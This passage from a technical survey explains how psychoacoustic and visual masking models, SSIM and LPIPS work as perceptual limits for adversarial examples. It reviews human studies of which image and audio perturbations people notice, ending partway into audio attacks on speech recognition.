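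Masking also extends in time. A loud sound can hide quieter ones for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it stops, but only for about 1 to 2 milliseconds before it starts. This difference matters to codec designers because the rounding errors in a block of sound spread over the whole block. If a drum is struck near the end of a block, some of the error comes before the drumbeat, where little masks it, and listeners hear a "pre-echo". An MP3 encoder can reduce this by switching to shorter blocks.

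### How a codec uses the threshold

An MPEG-1 encoder splits the sound into 32 frequency bands. For each band, the hearing model calculates the signal-to-mask ratio, which is the difference in decibels between the sound in that band and the masking threshold. In Layers I and II, the encoder then works out

mask-to-noise ratio = signal-to-noise ratio − signal-to-mask ratio

If a band's mask-to-noise ratio (its signal-to-noise ratio minus its signal-to-mask ratio) is positive, the rounding noise is below the masking threshold. For example, if two bands both have a signal-to-noise ratio of 12 dB but have signal-to-mask ratios of 20 dB and 5 dB, their mask-to-noise ratios are −8 dB and 7 dB, so only the first band's noise is audible. The encoder gives more bits to the band with the lowest mask-to-noise ratio, recalculates and repeats until it has no bits left. An MP3 encoder instead rounds the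 values, measures the resulting noise and repeats with finer steps in the bands that have too much.

The tolerable error can vary greatly within a single frame. In a pop song that Painter and Spanias analyze, some parts of the spectrum need a signal-to-noise ratio above 20 dB, so the noise must have less than a hundredth of the signal's energy. Other parts need less than 3 dB, so the noise can have more than half the signal's energy. Some high frequencies need no bits because the rest of the music hides them.

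The committee behind the standard chose clips that were hard to compress to test its codec. According to Pan, expert listeners in ideal conditions still could not reliably distinguish the originals from versions compressed to a sixth of their size. This is good evidence that the approach works for coding noise. With stronger compression, a codec may not have enough bits to keep all its errors below the threshold.

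### Two tones of equal energy

Suppose a recording contains a steady 1 kHz tone at 60 dB, and someone adds a second tone at 30 dB. The first tone is at 8.5 Bark, so its masking threshold starts about 8.4 dB below its own level (6.025 + 0.275 × 8.5). Toward higher frequencies, the threshold falls by 19.6 dB per Bark (27 − 0.37 × 20).

At 1.1 kHz, 0.62 Bark from the masker, the threshold is about 60 − 8.4 − 12.1 = 39.5 dB. A 30 dB tone added there is 9.5 dB below the threshold, so the model predicts that nobody will hear it. At 4 kHz, the masker has no effect, and only the threshold in quiet remains, at −3.4 dB. The same tone there is 33 dB above the threshold and easy to hear.

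| Frequency of the added 30 dB tone | Masking threshold | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 kHz | 33.8 dB | inaudible |
| 1.1 kHz | 39.5 dB | inaudible |
| 1.3 kHz | 17.9 dB | audible |
| 4 kHz | −3.4 dB | audible |

Whatever its frequency, the added tone has a thousandth of the original tone's energy, so the signal-to-noise ratio is always 30 dB and the L2 norm of the added tone is always the same. Its L-infinity norm does not change either, because its largest value is always about 3% of the original tone's. The L0 norm does not help, since the added tone alters nearly every sample. Therefore, no limit on any of these norms can allow the tone at 1.1 kHz but forbid it at 4 kHz.

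Engineers demonstrated the same point with music at a 1993 convention of the Audio Engineering Society. *Robert Harley on Noise/Mask Ratios* describes two noisy versions of one recording, both with a signal-to-noise ratio of 13.6 dB, so the noise had about 4% of the music's energy. In the first version, the noise was constant and equally strong at all frequencies, and the music sounded grossly distorted. In the second, the noise followed the music and stayed under the masking threshold, and Harley could barely hear it. Slaney (2025), in *13dB Miracle*, credits the example to the audio engineers JJ Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg. The difference Harley describes is very large, though the evidence is one journalist's account rather than a controlled listening test.

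### Just-noticeable differences in images

A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person detects under stated conditions. For images, it depends partly on how fine the changed pattern is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light and dark pairs that fit into one degree of the viewer's field of view. Contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint patterns, falls steeply for very fine ones.

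Viewing distance affects what people can see. In *DCT Basis Function Visibility*, Watson, Solomon and colleagues measured visibility thresholds at three distances, at which one degree of the visual field covered 16, 32 or 64 pixels. Light and dark stripes that alternate every pixel have 8 cycles per degree at the nearest distance and 32 at the farthest, where they are much harder to see.

The patterns in these experiments came from JPEG-style compression. JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns. One pattern is uniform, and the others are stripes and checks of varying fineness. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) calculates the amount of each pattern in a block, called its coefficient. JPEG saves space by rounding each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. Rounding changes a coefficient by at most half a step, so if t is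 the smallest change people can detect in a pattern, a step of 2t keeps the error at or below t.

The simplest approach uses one table of 64 thresholds for every image. Watson, in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, argues that this cannot be right because the visibility of an error depends on the image around it. His model adjusts each threshold in two ways. The first adjustment, luminance masking, reflects the fact that a change is harder to see against a brighter background:

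t′ = t × (brightness of the block / average brightness of the image)^0.649

The second adjustment, contrast masking, reflects the fact that a pattern which is already strong in a block hides changes to itself. If the original coefficient is c, the final threshold is

m = the larger of t′ and |c|^0.7 × t′^0.3

Dividing an error by m expresses it in just-noticeable differences.

Suppose a pattern has a basic threshold of 4, and an error changes its coefficient by 10. In a smooth block of average brightness that does not contain the pattern, the threshold stays at 4, so the error is 2.5 just-noticeable differences. In a block that is twice as bright and already has a coefficient of 100 for that pattern, the brightness raises the threshold to about 6.3, and the existing pattern raises it further to about 44. The same error is then 0.23 just-noticeable differences, so nobody should see it. Both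 errors add the same 8 by 8 pattern of pixel changes, so they have the same size in every Lp norm.

An image usually contains many errors, and people may notice several together even when each one alone is invisible. Watson combines them with a formula that is itself a kind of Lp norm:

total error = ( the sum of |error / m|^p )^(1/p)

Experiments on how people combine signals from different places suggest a p between 3 and 4. With p = 4, four errors of 0.8 just-noticeable differences each give a total of 1.13, just above the threshold. Watson totals the errors for each of the 64 patterns separately, while later versions often combine them all into one score.

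### SSIM and LPIPS

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two images directly, without a table of measured thresholds. Czolbe, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model*, give the formula for two patches X and Y as

SSIM(X, Y) = [ (2 m_X m_Y + c₁)(2 σ_XY + c₂) ] / [ (m_X² + m_Y² + c₁)(σ_X² + σ_Y² + c₂) ]

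Here m is the average pixel value of a patch, σ² is its variance and σ_XY is the covariance of the two patches, which measures how much their pixels rise and fall together. The constants c₁ and c₂, about 6.5 and 58.5 for 8-bit images, prevent division by numbers close to zero. The patches are 11 pixels wide. The score for an image is the average over all patch positions, and it equals 1 when the two images are identical.

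If an image patch has an average pixel value of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, brightening every pixel by 10 preserves the pattern and gives an SSIM score of 0.995. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 instead changes the patch by about the same amount in the L2 norm, but lowers the score to 0.90. In a smoother patch with a standard deviation of 5, the same noise lowers the score to 0.52. SSIM therefore penalizes noise less in busy areas, which is similar to contrast masking.

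Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) uses a neural network instead of a hand-written formula. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, start with a network that already classifies photographs. They feed it both images and compare its internal activations, the numbers that its layers pass on. Each layer has a grid of positions with a list of activations at each one. LPIPS scales each list to length 1 and then calculates

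d(x, x₀) = Σ over layers l of 1/(H_l W_l) × Σ over positions h, w of ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ_hw − ŷ₀_hw) ‖₂²

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled lists for the two images, H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer's grid, and w_l is a list of weights. The sign ⊙ means multiplying each difference by its own weight.

Suppose one position has the activations (3, 4) for the first image and (4, 3) for the second. Scaling turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights set to 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the activations for the second image were (6, 8) instead, scaling would give (0.6, 0.8) again and the contribution would be 0.

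LPIPS uses weights fitted to people's judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. For VGG, one of the networks they used, they fitted 1,472 weights to the answers and left the rest of the network unchanged. LPIPS agrees with people more often than SSIM or the L2 norm does.

### A limit that depends on the signal

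In all these methods, the permitted change depends on the signal and on where the change falls. A standard norm limit allows an attacker the same set of perturbations for every input, whereas a masking threshold changes that set with the input and allows larger changes at some frequencies, times or places than at others.

Perceptual limits based on Watson's model can still be easy to compute with. If an attacker may change each coefficient by up to one just-noticeable difference, the allowed set is a box, like an L-infinity ball but with a separate length for each side. An attack can clip the change in each coefficient to that coefficient's threshold, then check that the pixel values are still valid. Attacks on speech recognition have used audio thresholds in a similar way. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues,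 2018) takes its thresholds from the hearing model in MP3.

A norm gives the same distance from image A to image B as from B to A. Distances based on Watson's thresholds lack this mathematical convenience because the thresholds depend on which image is the original. In the earlier example, adding a pattern with a coefficient of 10 to a smooth block was a change of 2.5 just-noticeable differences, but removing the same pattern from a block that already has it is a change of only 1.3.

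Perceptual scores also take longer to compute than the L2 norm. Czolbe and colleagues timed 500 updates of 128 small color images on one graphics processor. The L2 norm took 0.3 seconds, SSIM 8.7 seconds, their version of Watson's model 16.2 seconds and LPIPS with VGG 56.8 seconds. An attack on a large network already needs a lot of computation, so using a slower score increases its total time by a smaller factor.

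Watson's model and SSIM compare each place in one image with the same place in the other, so they still have the shifted-edge problem from the previous section. Czolbe and colleagues replaced the DCT in Watson's model with a Fourier transform to make it less sensitive to small shifts. The Fourier transform separates a pattern's strength from its position, so their score can treat a small movement differently from a change in content.

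### Listeners, viewers and conditions

The thresholds describe typical people under particular conditions. According to Painter and Spanias, the curve for the threshold in quiet represents a young listener with acute hearing. It also comes from experiments with pure tones, while a codec's rounding noise is more complex.

A codec designer does not know how loudly people will play a recording. In the example with the two tones, turning the volume down by 35 dB puts the added 4 kHz tone at −5 dB, where nobody can hear it, although the file has not changed. MPEG-1 handles this by assuming a volume at which the quietest sound the file can hold is close to 0 dB. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* also mentions that small loudspeakers distort sound and may expose noise that the music should have hidden. Designers therefore often use less masking than the experiments allow.

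Stereo sound can also make masked noise audible. If the music seems to come from the center and the noise differs between the left and right channels, listeners can use the difference in direction to hear noise that the music would mask in either channel alone.

For images, *A visual detection model for DCT coefficient quantization* adjusts its thresholds for display brightness, stray light, pixel size and viewing distance. Zooming in or moving closer changes these conditions. Watson's model also simplifies masking by assuming that a pattern hides only changes to itself within the same block, although Watson notes that similar patterns and neighboring blocks may have an effect too.

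A more serious difficulty with applying these models to adversarial examples is that an attacker's search may find the mistakes in a model of hearing or vision, whereas rounding errors are not chosen to exploit them. If the model sets a threshold too high at some frequency, an attack that needs energy there can stay within the threshold and still be audible. One possible source of such mistakes is the usual energy-based calculation, which research cited by Painter and Spanias suggests may be valid only if the masker covers at least as wide a range of frequencies as the sound it hides. A codec's success in listening tests is therefore encouraging for this use, but optimized perturbations need their own listening tests.

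Even a perfect threshold would exclude many visible changes that leave the correct label the same, and a useful classifier should withstand those too.

### Fooling a perceptual distance

Another weakness of LPIPS is that it relies on the same kind of neural network that adversarial examples fool. An attacker could look for a visible change that has a tiny LPIPS distance and so stays within a limit set on that distance. They could also look for invisible changes with a large distance, which would make LPIPS unreliable for comparing images.

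The data behind LPIPS offer little protection against either attack. Zhang and colleagues used noise, blur, color changes, shifts, warping, JPEG compression and the typical flaws of image-processing networks, but no adversarial perturbations. When they trained the whole network on people's answers, instead of training only the final weights, it agreed better with people on the distortions it had trained on but worse on the output of real image-processing software.

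Czolbe and colleagues found evidence of such blind spots when they trained autoencoders to generate images. An autoencoder is a network that reduces an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. Training adjusts the network to minimize the distance between the original and the rebuilt image. If the distance has a blind spot, the network may learn to make errors that the distance doesn't register.

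Generators trained with LPIPS on photographs of celebrities reproduced fine details such as strands of hair, but also strong artifacts, including grid-like patterns. On handwritten digits, one version of LPIPS led to unnatural shapes. Another led to images that nobody could recognize as digits, even though it matched people's judgments of ordinary distortions better than the first. Czolbe and colleagues explain that networks for recognizing objects learn to ignore noise and blur, which makes LPIPS less sensitive to them.

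The experiment shows that an optimizer can reach low LPIPS scores with images that look plainly wrong, even when nobody designed it as an attack. The evidence is limited because the researchers judged the images by eye, and the digits were very different from the photographs used to develop LPIPS.

Hand-built models also miss some visible differences. Czolbe and colleagues found that Watson's model, with its default settings, underestimated differences in images with a lot of fine detail. They also warn that a powerful generator can exploit the model's fixed grid of blocks and leave visible flaws at the block edges. They fitted the model's settings to human judgments to address the first problem, and moved the grid at random during training to address the second. Their generators then produced sharp faces with few artifacts, although the skin looked too smooth.

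Researchers have tried to make learned distances harder to fool. E-LPIPS, which Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen introduced in 2019, compares images under many random transformations, so that a perturbation has to work against all of them. In 2023 Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed R-LPIPS, which uses adversarial training, and LipSim, which limits how fast the score can change, much as *LipNeXt* does for a classifier's output. LipSim's certificate covers perturbations within an L2 ball, which suggests that even a perceptual distance may need an ordinary norm limit to make its own robustness provable.

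## Experiments on which image changes people notice

The measurements behind Watson's model and LPIPS did not involve adversarial perturbations. Several research groups have since shown adversarial images to people, but they gave them different tasks. Some viewers had to say when a change became visible, some had to name what a picture showed, and others had to pick the more realistic of two pictures. A change can pass one of these tests and fail another, for example when viewers notice it but can still name what the picture shows.

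### Strengthening a change until someone sees it

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested norms most directly in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw a photograph and used the arrow keys to strengthen a change to it one step at a time, or to weaken the change, as far back as the original. Participants submitted the image at the just-noticeable point, when it first looked different from the original.

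The photographs showed a panda, a macaw and a cat, and each had 268,203 values. Each photograph had ten perturbation directions, which are fixed patterns of change whose strength the participant controlled. Eight of the patterns moved 1, 288, 30,603 or all of the values by the same number of steps, raising those below 128 and lowering the others. Depending on the pattern, the altered values formed a rectangle in the center, scattered dots or a patch around the animal's eyes. The researchers produced the last two patterns by running two real attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, against the image classifier Inception V3.

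Sen and colleagues used four extra trials to check whether people were paying attention. The photograph stayed the same until step 20, when heavy noise appeared. They kept only the people who stopped between steps 18 and 22 all four times, which left 42 of the 68.

If a norm matched human vision, each photograph would have a single threshold, and people would notice every change above it and none below it. The threshold could differ between photographs, but all just-noticeable changes to the same photograph would have about the same norm. The medians were far apart:

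| Photograph and norm | One change | Another change |
|---|---|---|
| Panda, L1 | Gradient-sign attack: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 |
| Macaw, L2 | Projected gradient attack: 1,049 | Every value, equal steps: 4,402 |
| Cat, L-infinity | Rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels: 35 | Square of 101 by 101 pixels: 12 |

The L0 norm counts only how many values were altered. Strengthening a pattern doesn't change that count, so L0 cannot explain why a change is invisible at one strength and visible at another.

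The just-noticeable gradient-sign attack on the panda image comes to about 4 steps per value when spread over all 268,203 values. The usual L-infinity limit for ImageNet is 4/255, so a typical participant who could go back to the original could just see this attack at the limit.

### A comparison that rules out every norm

Testing norms one at a time leaves open the possibility that some untested value of p matches what people notice. Sen and colleagues ruled this out by changing the cat photograph in two ways. Both changes altered the red component of 288 pixels, but in one the altered pixels were scattered over the whole picture and in the other they were around the cat's eyes.

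The median participant noticed the change to the eyes at a strength of 37 and the scattered change at 62. If noticeability depended only on an Lp norm, these two strengths would be equal. A pattern that changes s values by a steps each has an Lp norm of a × s^(1/p). Both patterns have the same s, so at equal strength a they have the same Lp norm for every p.

| Norm at the median just-noticeable point | Scattered | On the eyes |
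|---|---|---|
| L1 | 17,856 | 10,656 |
| L2 | 1,052 | 628 |
| L3 | 409 | 244 |
| L-infinity | 62 | 37 |

The first number is about 1.7 times the second in every row, and this ratio would be the same for any other p above zero. If people were equally sensitive to both changes, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 100,000 experiments. The difference probably arises because people look at the eyes.

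Color also affects whether people notice a change. On the panda image, participants noticed a change to the red component of 288 scattered pixels at a median strength of 57.5. When the change instead covered all three color components of 96 pixels, which alters the same number of values, the median was 31.

In a third result, participants noticed a change to a square in the middle of the panda photograph at a strength of 6, but did not notice a change to the entire photograph until 9.5. At any given strength, the larger change has at least as large a norm, so if the norm predicted what people notice, they would have noticed the larger change at the same strength or a lower one. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white animal.

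One clear counterexample refutes the claim that some norm fits every image, so three photographs are enough for that, though too few to show how large the error usually is. A factor of 1.7 might be tolerable in a rough guide, but the L1 figures for the panda differ by a factor of 120.

### How other measures fared

Sen and colleagues applied the same reasoning to three alternatives. Earth mover's distance treats each image as a histogram and measures the least movement needed to turn one histogram into the other. In the cat image, just-noticeable changes to a small rectangle and to the whole image had very different earth mover's distances. SSIM scores also varied across kinds of just-noticeable changes.

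The network embedding was the 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. For the macaw, the median embedding distance between the original and the just-noticeable image was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the projected gradient attack. This was a hard test for the embedding because the researchers had built that attack to mislead the same network, and a perturbation designed to disturb a network's output tends to change the activations there a lot, regardless of what people see.

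None of these measures is correct, but some may be better approximations than others. To compare them, Sen and colleagues calculated how much each measure varied across all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph. A perfect measure would not vary at all. The 3-norm varied less than earth mover's distance, SSIM, the embedding and the usual norms, but it still varied considerably.

An exponent of 3 is similar to the one in Watson's model, but Watson applied his to errors already divided by their visibility thresholds, not to raw pixel changes. The ranking also depends on how the researchers scaled the measures. They divided each distance by the distance between the photograph and a black image, so a measure that assigns black images a very large distance gets a small spread almost automatically.

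Few researchers had checked which image changes people notice before choosing a norm. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Of those 27, about half used norms because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. The rest gave no justification.

### Small changes that alter the answer and large ones that look natural

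Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people what they saw rather than whether they saw a change. They ran three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L-infinity, with 399 participants in all. Each participant chose one of ten categories for each of 25 small images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and a third saw images that the researchers had altered to mislead people as well as the network. Both kinds of altered image stayed close to the originals in the norm being studied.

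No participant saw both an original image and its altered version. If the two groups label them differently, the images must look different in some important way. Matching labels mean the images are probably similar, though someone might still see a difference.

In their L0 study, Sharif and colleagues used 75 MNIST digits. Changing about 4% of the pixels, or roughly 31 of 784, reduced people's accuracy to 3%. Earlier attacks had changed a comparable number of pixels. So of two changes with about the same L0 norm, one can leave a digit readable and the other can turn it into something else, as Tramèr and colleagues also found later. The result shows what the thresholds permit. Sharif and colleagues add that it does not mean earlier adversarial examples were visible, because those attacks were not designed to mislead people.

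Sen and colleagues object that labeling is an insensitive test, since people can notice much smaller changes to a normal-sized photograph than it takes to make them mistake its subject. The two studies therefore measure different failures. Sharif and colleagues found changes that a limit should have excluded even under the loosest standard, which is that people still give the image the same label.

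Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, looked for large changes that people accept. One of their attacks recolors a photograph by feeding a gray version to a network that adds color, then adjusting the hints that guide the network until a classifier errs. It mostly leaves alone areas where only one color is plausible, such as a road, and changes areas where many are, such as an umbrella. The other attack transfers fine texture from a similar photograph of the class the attacker wants the classifier to report.

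In the viewing study, 598 people saw pairs of images, one real and one altered, for three seconds and chose the more realistic. A preference of 0.5 means they picked the altered image as often as the real one. For comparison, the researchers tested a conventional attack with small and large limits.

| Attack | L-infinity (pixel values from 0 to 1) | L2, as the study scales it | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
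| Conventional, small | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| Conventional, larger | 0.21 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| Conventional, largest | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.332 |
| Recoloring | 0.425 | 0.059 | 0.476 |
| Texture | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.433 |

The recoloring had an L-infinity norm more than 13 times the customary 8/255, yet viewers barely lowered their ratings. They rated conventional noise much lower, even though its L-infinity norm was smaller. The L2 norm matches these ratings better, since the strong noise was about twice as large as the recoloring by that measure. But it still gets one comparison wrong, because viewers liked the texture change less than the recoloring even though the texture change was smaller.

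These scores measure realism rather than visibility. A viewer may see that an umbrella is red in one picture and blue in another without knowing which is real. The pairs may also often have shown different scenes. Each attack had 200 altered images but 600 different pairs, and viewers strongly preferred some subjects to others, with preference for one version of the recoloring attack ranging from 0.30 for photocopiers to 0.65 for mergansers, a kind of duck. The experiment is good evidence that large changes can look natural, but not that people would miss them beside the original.

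### The viewing study of seven attack types

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) reported a larger study of visibility in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They generated adversarial versions of ImageNet photographs with seven types of attack, each at three strengths. Viewers saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. They then said whether the two were the same. Zhang and colleagues had used the same procedure when they developed LPIPS.

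The study collected about 14,000 judgments of 2,800 image pairs. Viewers also saw some pairs of identical images and called 4.1% of them different, so a rate near 4% means an attack was practically invisible under these conditions.

| Attack type | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity limit of 2, 4 or 8 out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
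| Small shifts of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recoloring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| LPIPS limit, projected gradient search | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPIPS limit, Lagrangian search | 14% | 27% | 45% |

At the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255, viewers called 11% of pairs different, only 7 percentage points above the rate for identical pairs. At 8/255, they called 39% different. An L-infinity limit of 4/255 is therefore a reasonable proxy for what people miss at a glance, but 8/255 is not, at least for photographs of this size. Researchers usually apply the 8/255 limit to the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, which this study did not test.

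Sen's typical participant could barely see a gradient-sign attack of about 4 steps per value. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 11%, because Sen's participants could spend as long as they liked on one photograph and switch back and forth, while Laidlaw's had one second per image. The attacks also differed, since Laidlaw and colleagues built each one against a classifier trained to resist it.

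Results for recoloring depend heavily on the question viewers are asked. In this study, viewers called 75% of pairs different at the largest strength. Bhattad and colleagues used another recoloring method, so the figures are not directly comparable, but people can easily notice that two pictures differ in color and still find both natural.

### Why LPIPS can correlate well and still miss single images

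Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the viewers' answers with several computed distances. For each attack at each strength, they took the average LPIPS distance and the share of pairs that viewers called different. With AlexNet as the underlying network, the correlation between the two was 0.94, so average LPIPS distance accounted for about 88% of the variation in that share. Even with an untrained network, LPIPS correlated better with viewers' answers than the L2 norm did.

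This is compatible with Sen and colleagues' rejection of network embeddings, partly because they did not test LPIPS. The embedding they tested was a single layer of a different network, without the scaling that LPIPS applies.

A correlation between attacks' average distances and average detection rates is weak evidence that distance predicts whether people will notice the change in a single image. Suppose a mild attack produces two images with distances of 0.2 and 0.6, and viewers notice the change in 30% and 10% of trials, respectively. A stronger attack produces two images with distances of 0.6 and 1.0, and viewers notice the change in 60% and 40% of trials. The averages are 0.4 and 20% for the mild attack, and 0.8 and 50% for the stronger one, so average distance ranks the attacks correctly. Within each attack, however, viewers notice the image with the larger distance less often.

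Sen and colleagues looked for a distance measure's errors within single photographs. Participants adjusted each change until they could just see it, so a correct measure had to give all those changes the same distance. The correlation of 0.94 is a much easier standard to meet. Part of it comes from using three strengths of each attack, since almost any distance rises when an attack gets stronger.

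The attacks in the last two rows of the table had the same LPIPS limits, but at the medium limit viewers noticed 9% of one and 27% of the other. An LPIPS limit therefore does not determine how often people notice an attack. The difference does not prove that changes with equal LPIPS distances differ in visibility, because the first attack may not have reached the limit.

LPIPS therefore seems useful for setting different attacks to roughly comparable strengths, which was one of the study's aims. However, the evidence does not support using it to declare that the change to a particular image is imperceptible.

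### Changes that influence people's choices

The standard attack problem assumes that a small perturbation changes the model's answer but not a person's. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* and found that perturbations that worked on many different computer vision models also influenced people who had only a short time to look.

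*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger follow-up involving some of the same researchers. The team first showed 38 people a picture very briefly, followed by a moving high-contrast pattern. The participants then chose between the true label and the one the attack targeted, such as dog and cat. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps.

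As a control, the researchers added the same perturbation upside down. Flipping it keeps its norm the same but mostly stops it from fooling networks, because the changes no longer line up with the picture. People made about 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the perturbation the right way up. Some of that effect may have come from covering up useful details. Even when participants could look at pictures of cats and dogs for as long as they wanted, their error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

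Three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used smaller perturbations of 2 to 16 steps and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given animal or object, such as a cat. In two of the experiments, the photograph did not show that animal or object. Participants' choices matched a network's roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than expected by chance, and this bias grew with the size of the perturbation.

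In one of these experiments, the second version contained the same perturbation flipped from left to right. The two perturbations had the same norm, yet people favored one version over the other. A norm limit does not determine whether people see a change or how it affects their judgments.

Noticing a change is therefore separate from being influenced by it. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people may detect a perturbation within the usual limits but dismiss it as harmless noise. The perturbations still shifted their participants' choices. The experiments measured choices rather than awareness, so they do not show that completely invisible changes have an effect. The effect was also small and appeared when participants had to choose between nearly identical pictures. The results give no reason to think that a person would call a photograph of an elephant a clock, as a network might.

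Earlier claims that people and networks agree about adversarial images have held up less well than the 2023 results. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports weak agreement that varied greatly between people and images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from people making educated guesses, based on features such as color, from a short list of possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. The upside-down and left-right controls make the 2023 results harder to explain this way.

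### Seeing the original makes the task easier

Participants in Sen's study knew to expect a change and could return to the original at any time. Laidlaw's viewers saw both images within about two seconds. In practice, most people who see an adversarial image have only the altered version and haven't been told to look for changes, so they would probably miss many that these viewers caught. Sen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their design.

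Experiments with short viewing times can also underestimate how noticeable a change is. Someone who inspects a suspicious picture for several minutes, or zooms in, may find a change that most viewers miss in one second. Researchers also have little control over screen brightness and viewing distance in online studies.

Showing an altered image on its own, as Sharif and colleagues did, is closer to ordinary viewing. But their participants only had to name the digit or object, and someone can name it correctly while thinking the picture looks strange. None of these experiments tested whether that person would then become suspicious and act on it. Their thresholds describe what people can see under test conditions, which may differ a good deal from what would expose an attacker.

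### Viewers or computed scores

Researchers can ask people to judge image similarity during the attack instead of choosing a formula for it. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) describe a search that generates a small batch of altered images and shows them to a person, who picks the ones closest to the original. The algorithm uses those picks to generate the next batch. About ten rounds were enough to find an image that the classifier got wrong, even for networks trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. Different people made consistent choices, and these could differ from a ranking by the L1 norm.

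The method is practical for a few images, but a benchmark requires far more answers. At ten questions per image, the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 would need 100,000 answers for every model. A computed score takes almost no effort by comparison, and anyone can reproduce it. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) already used LPIPS and SSIM as such scores in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*. They combined added noise with small spatial distortions and found that the combination caused more errors than either alone at the same computed distortion.

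Some recent papers still rely on computed scores, as Muthukumar and colleagues did in 2025 with DreamSim. In October 2026, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks with an L1 limit, which often make large changes to a few pixel values. They also capped the change to each value at 32/255 or less, depending on the attack and model. In the median case, the capped attacks on standard models kept 97% of the uncapped attacks' success, while their largest single change was 80% smaller. LPIPS and DISTS, another learned image distance, also fell for selected ImageNet attacks. Shirian and colleagues say that lower scores do not establish that people cannot see the changes.

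Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, compared norms with p between 1 and 2. They used formulas to measure how few pixels each attack mainly changed and how smooth the changes were, two qualities that researchers often associate with imperceptibility. Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 best balanced the two. They chose ε, which sets the size of an attack, so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, because they consider the usual method, choosing ε by visual inspection, arbitrary. This makes the norms easier to compare but does not make the attacks equally visible. The 3-norm, which came closest to human judgments in Sen's experiment, lies outside the range they tested.

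Three papers show that researchers still publish comparisons of perturbations without new viewing experiments, years after Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and pixel norms do not match what people notice. This sample is too small to show how common human studies are today.

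## Speech recognition experiments with hearing thresholds and listening tests

In 2018, researchers attacking speech recognition began replacing the norm with a model of hearing and asking people to listen to the results. Their experiments show how a perceptual limit works in practice.

### A quiet perturbation that people could hear

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. They aimed to make it output a sentence of their choice with every letter correct. Following the convention in image research, they measured the perturbation with the L-infinity norm, which here is the largest change to any one sample of the sound wave.

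Carlini and Wagner expressed the norm of the perturbation in decibels relative to the largest sample value in the original recording. On 100 clips with ten target sentences each, the attack always succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 dB. At that level, the largest change is about 2.8% of the recording's largest value, similar to the customary image limit of 8/255, or about 3%. They compared 31 dB to the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room.

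According to Qin and colleagues, the L-infinity norm leads an attack to add a little noise consistently throughout a clip. These perturbations were audible because, although a loud vowel may mask the noise, the pauses between words hardly mask it at all.

Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their measure might be imperfect but expected a small enough perturbation to be imperceptible. They put their clips online and encouraged readers to listen, but did not run a listening test. When Qin and colleagues ran one in 2019, listeners reported noise in 66% of the clips made with this attack.

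### Putting a hearing model into the attack

Schönherr and colleagues objected that a limit borrowed from images doesn't account for the sensitivities of human hearing. Their attack uses the masking threshold of the original recording and makes smaller changes where the threshold leaves little room for them. A setting called λ (lambda) lets the perturbation exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels. At 0, the perturbation is meant to stay under the threshold everywhere, while at 40 it can go well above it.

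Qin and colleagues instead combined success and audibility in one score, which the attack tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = recognition loss + α × masking loss

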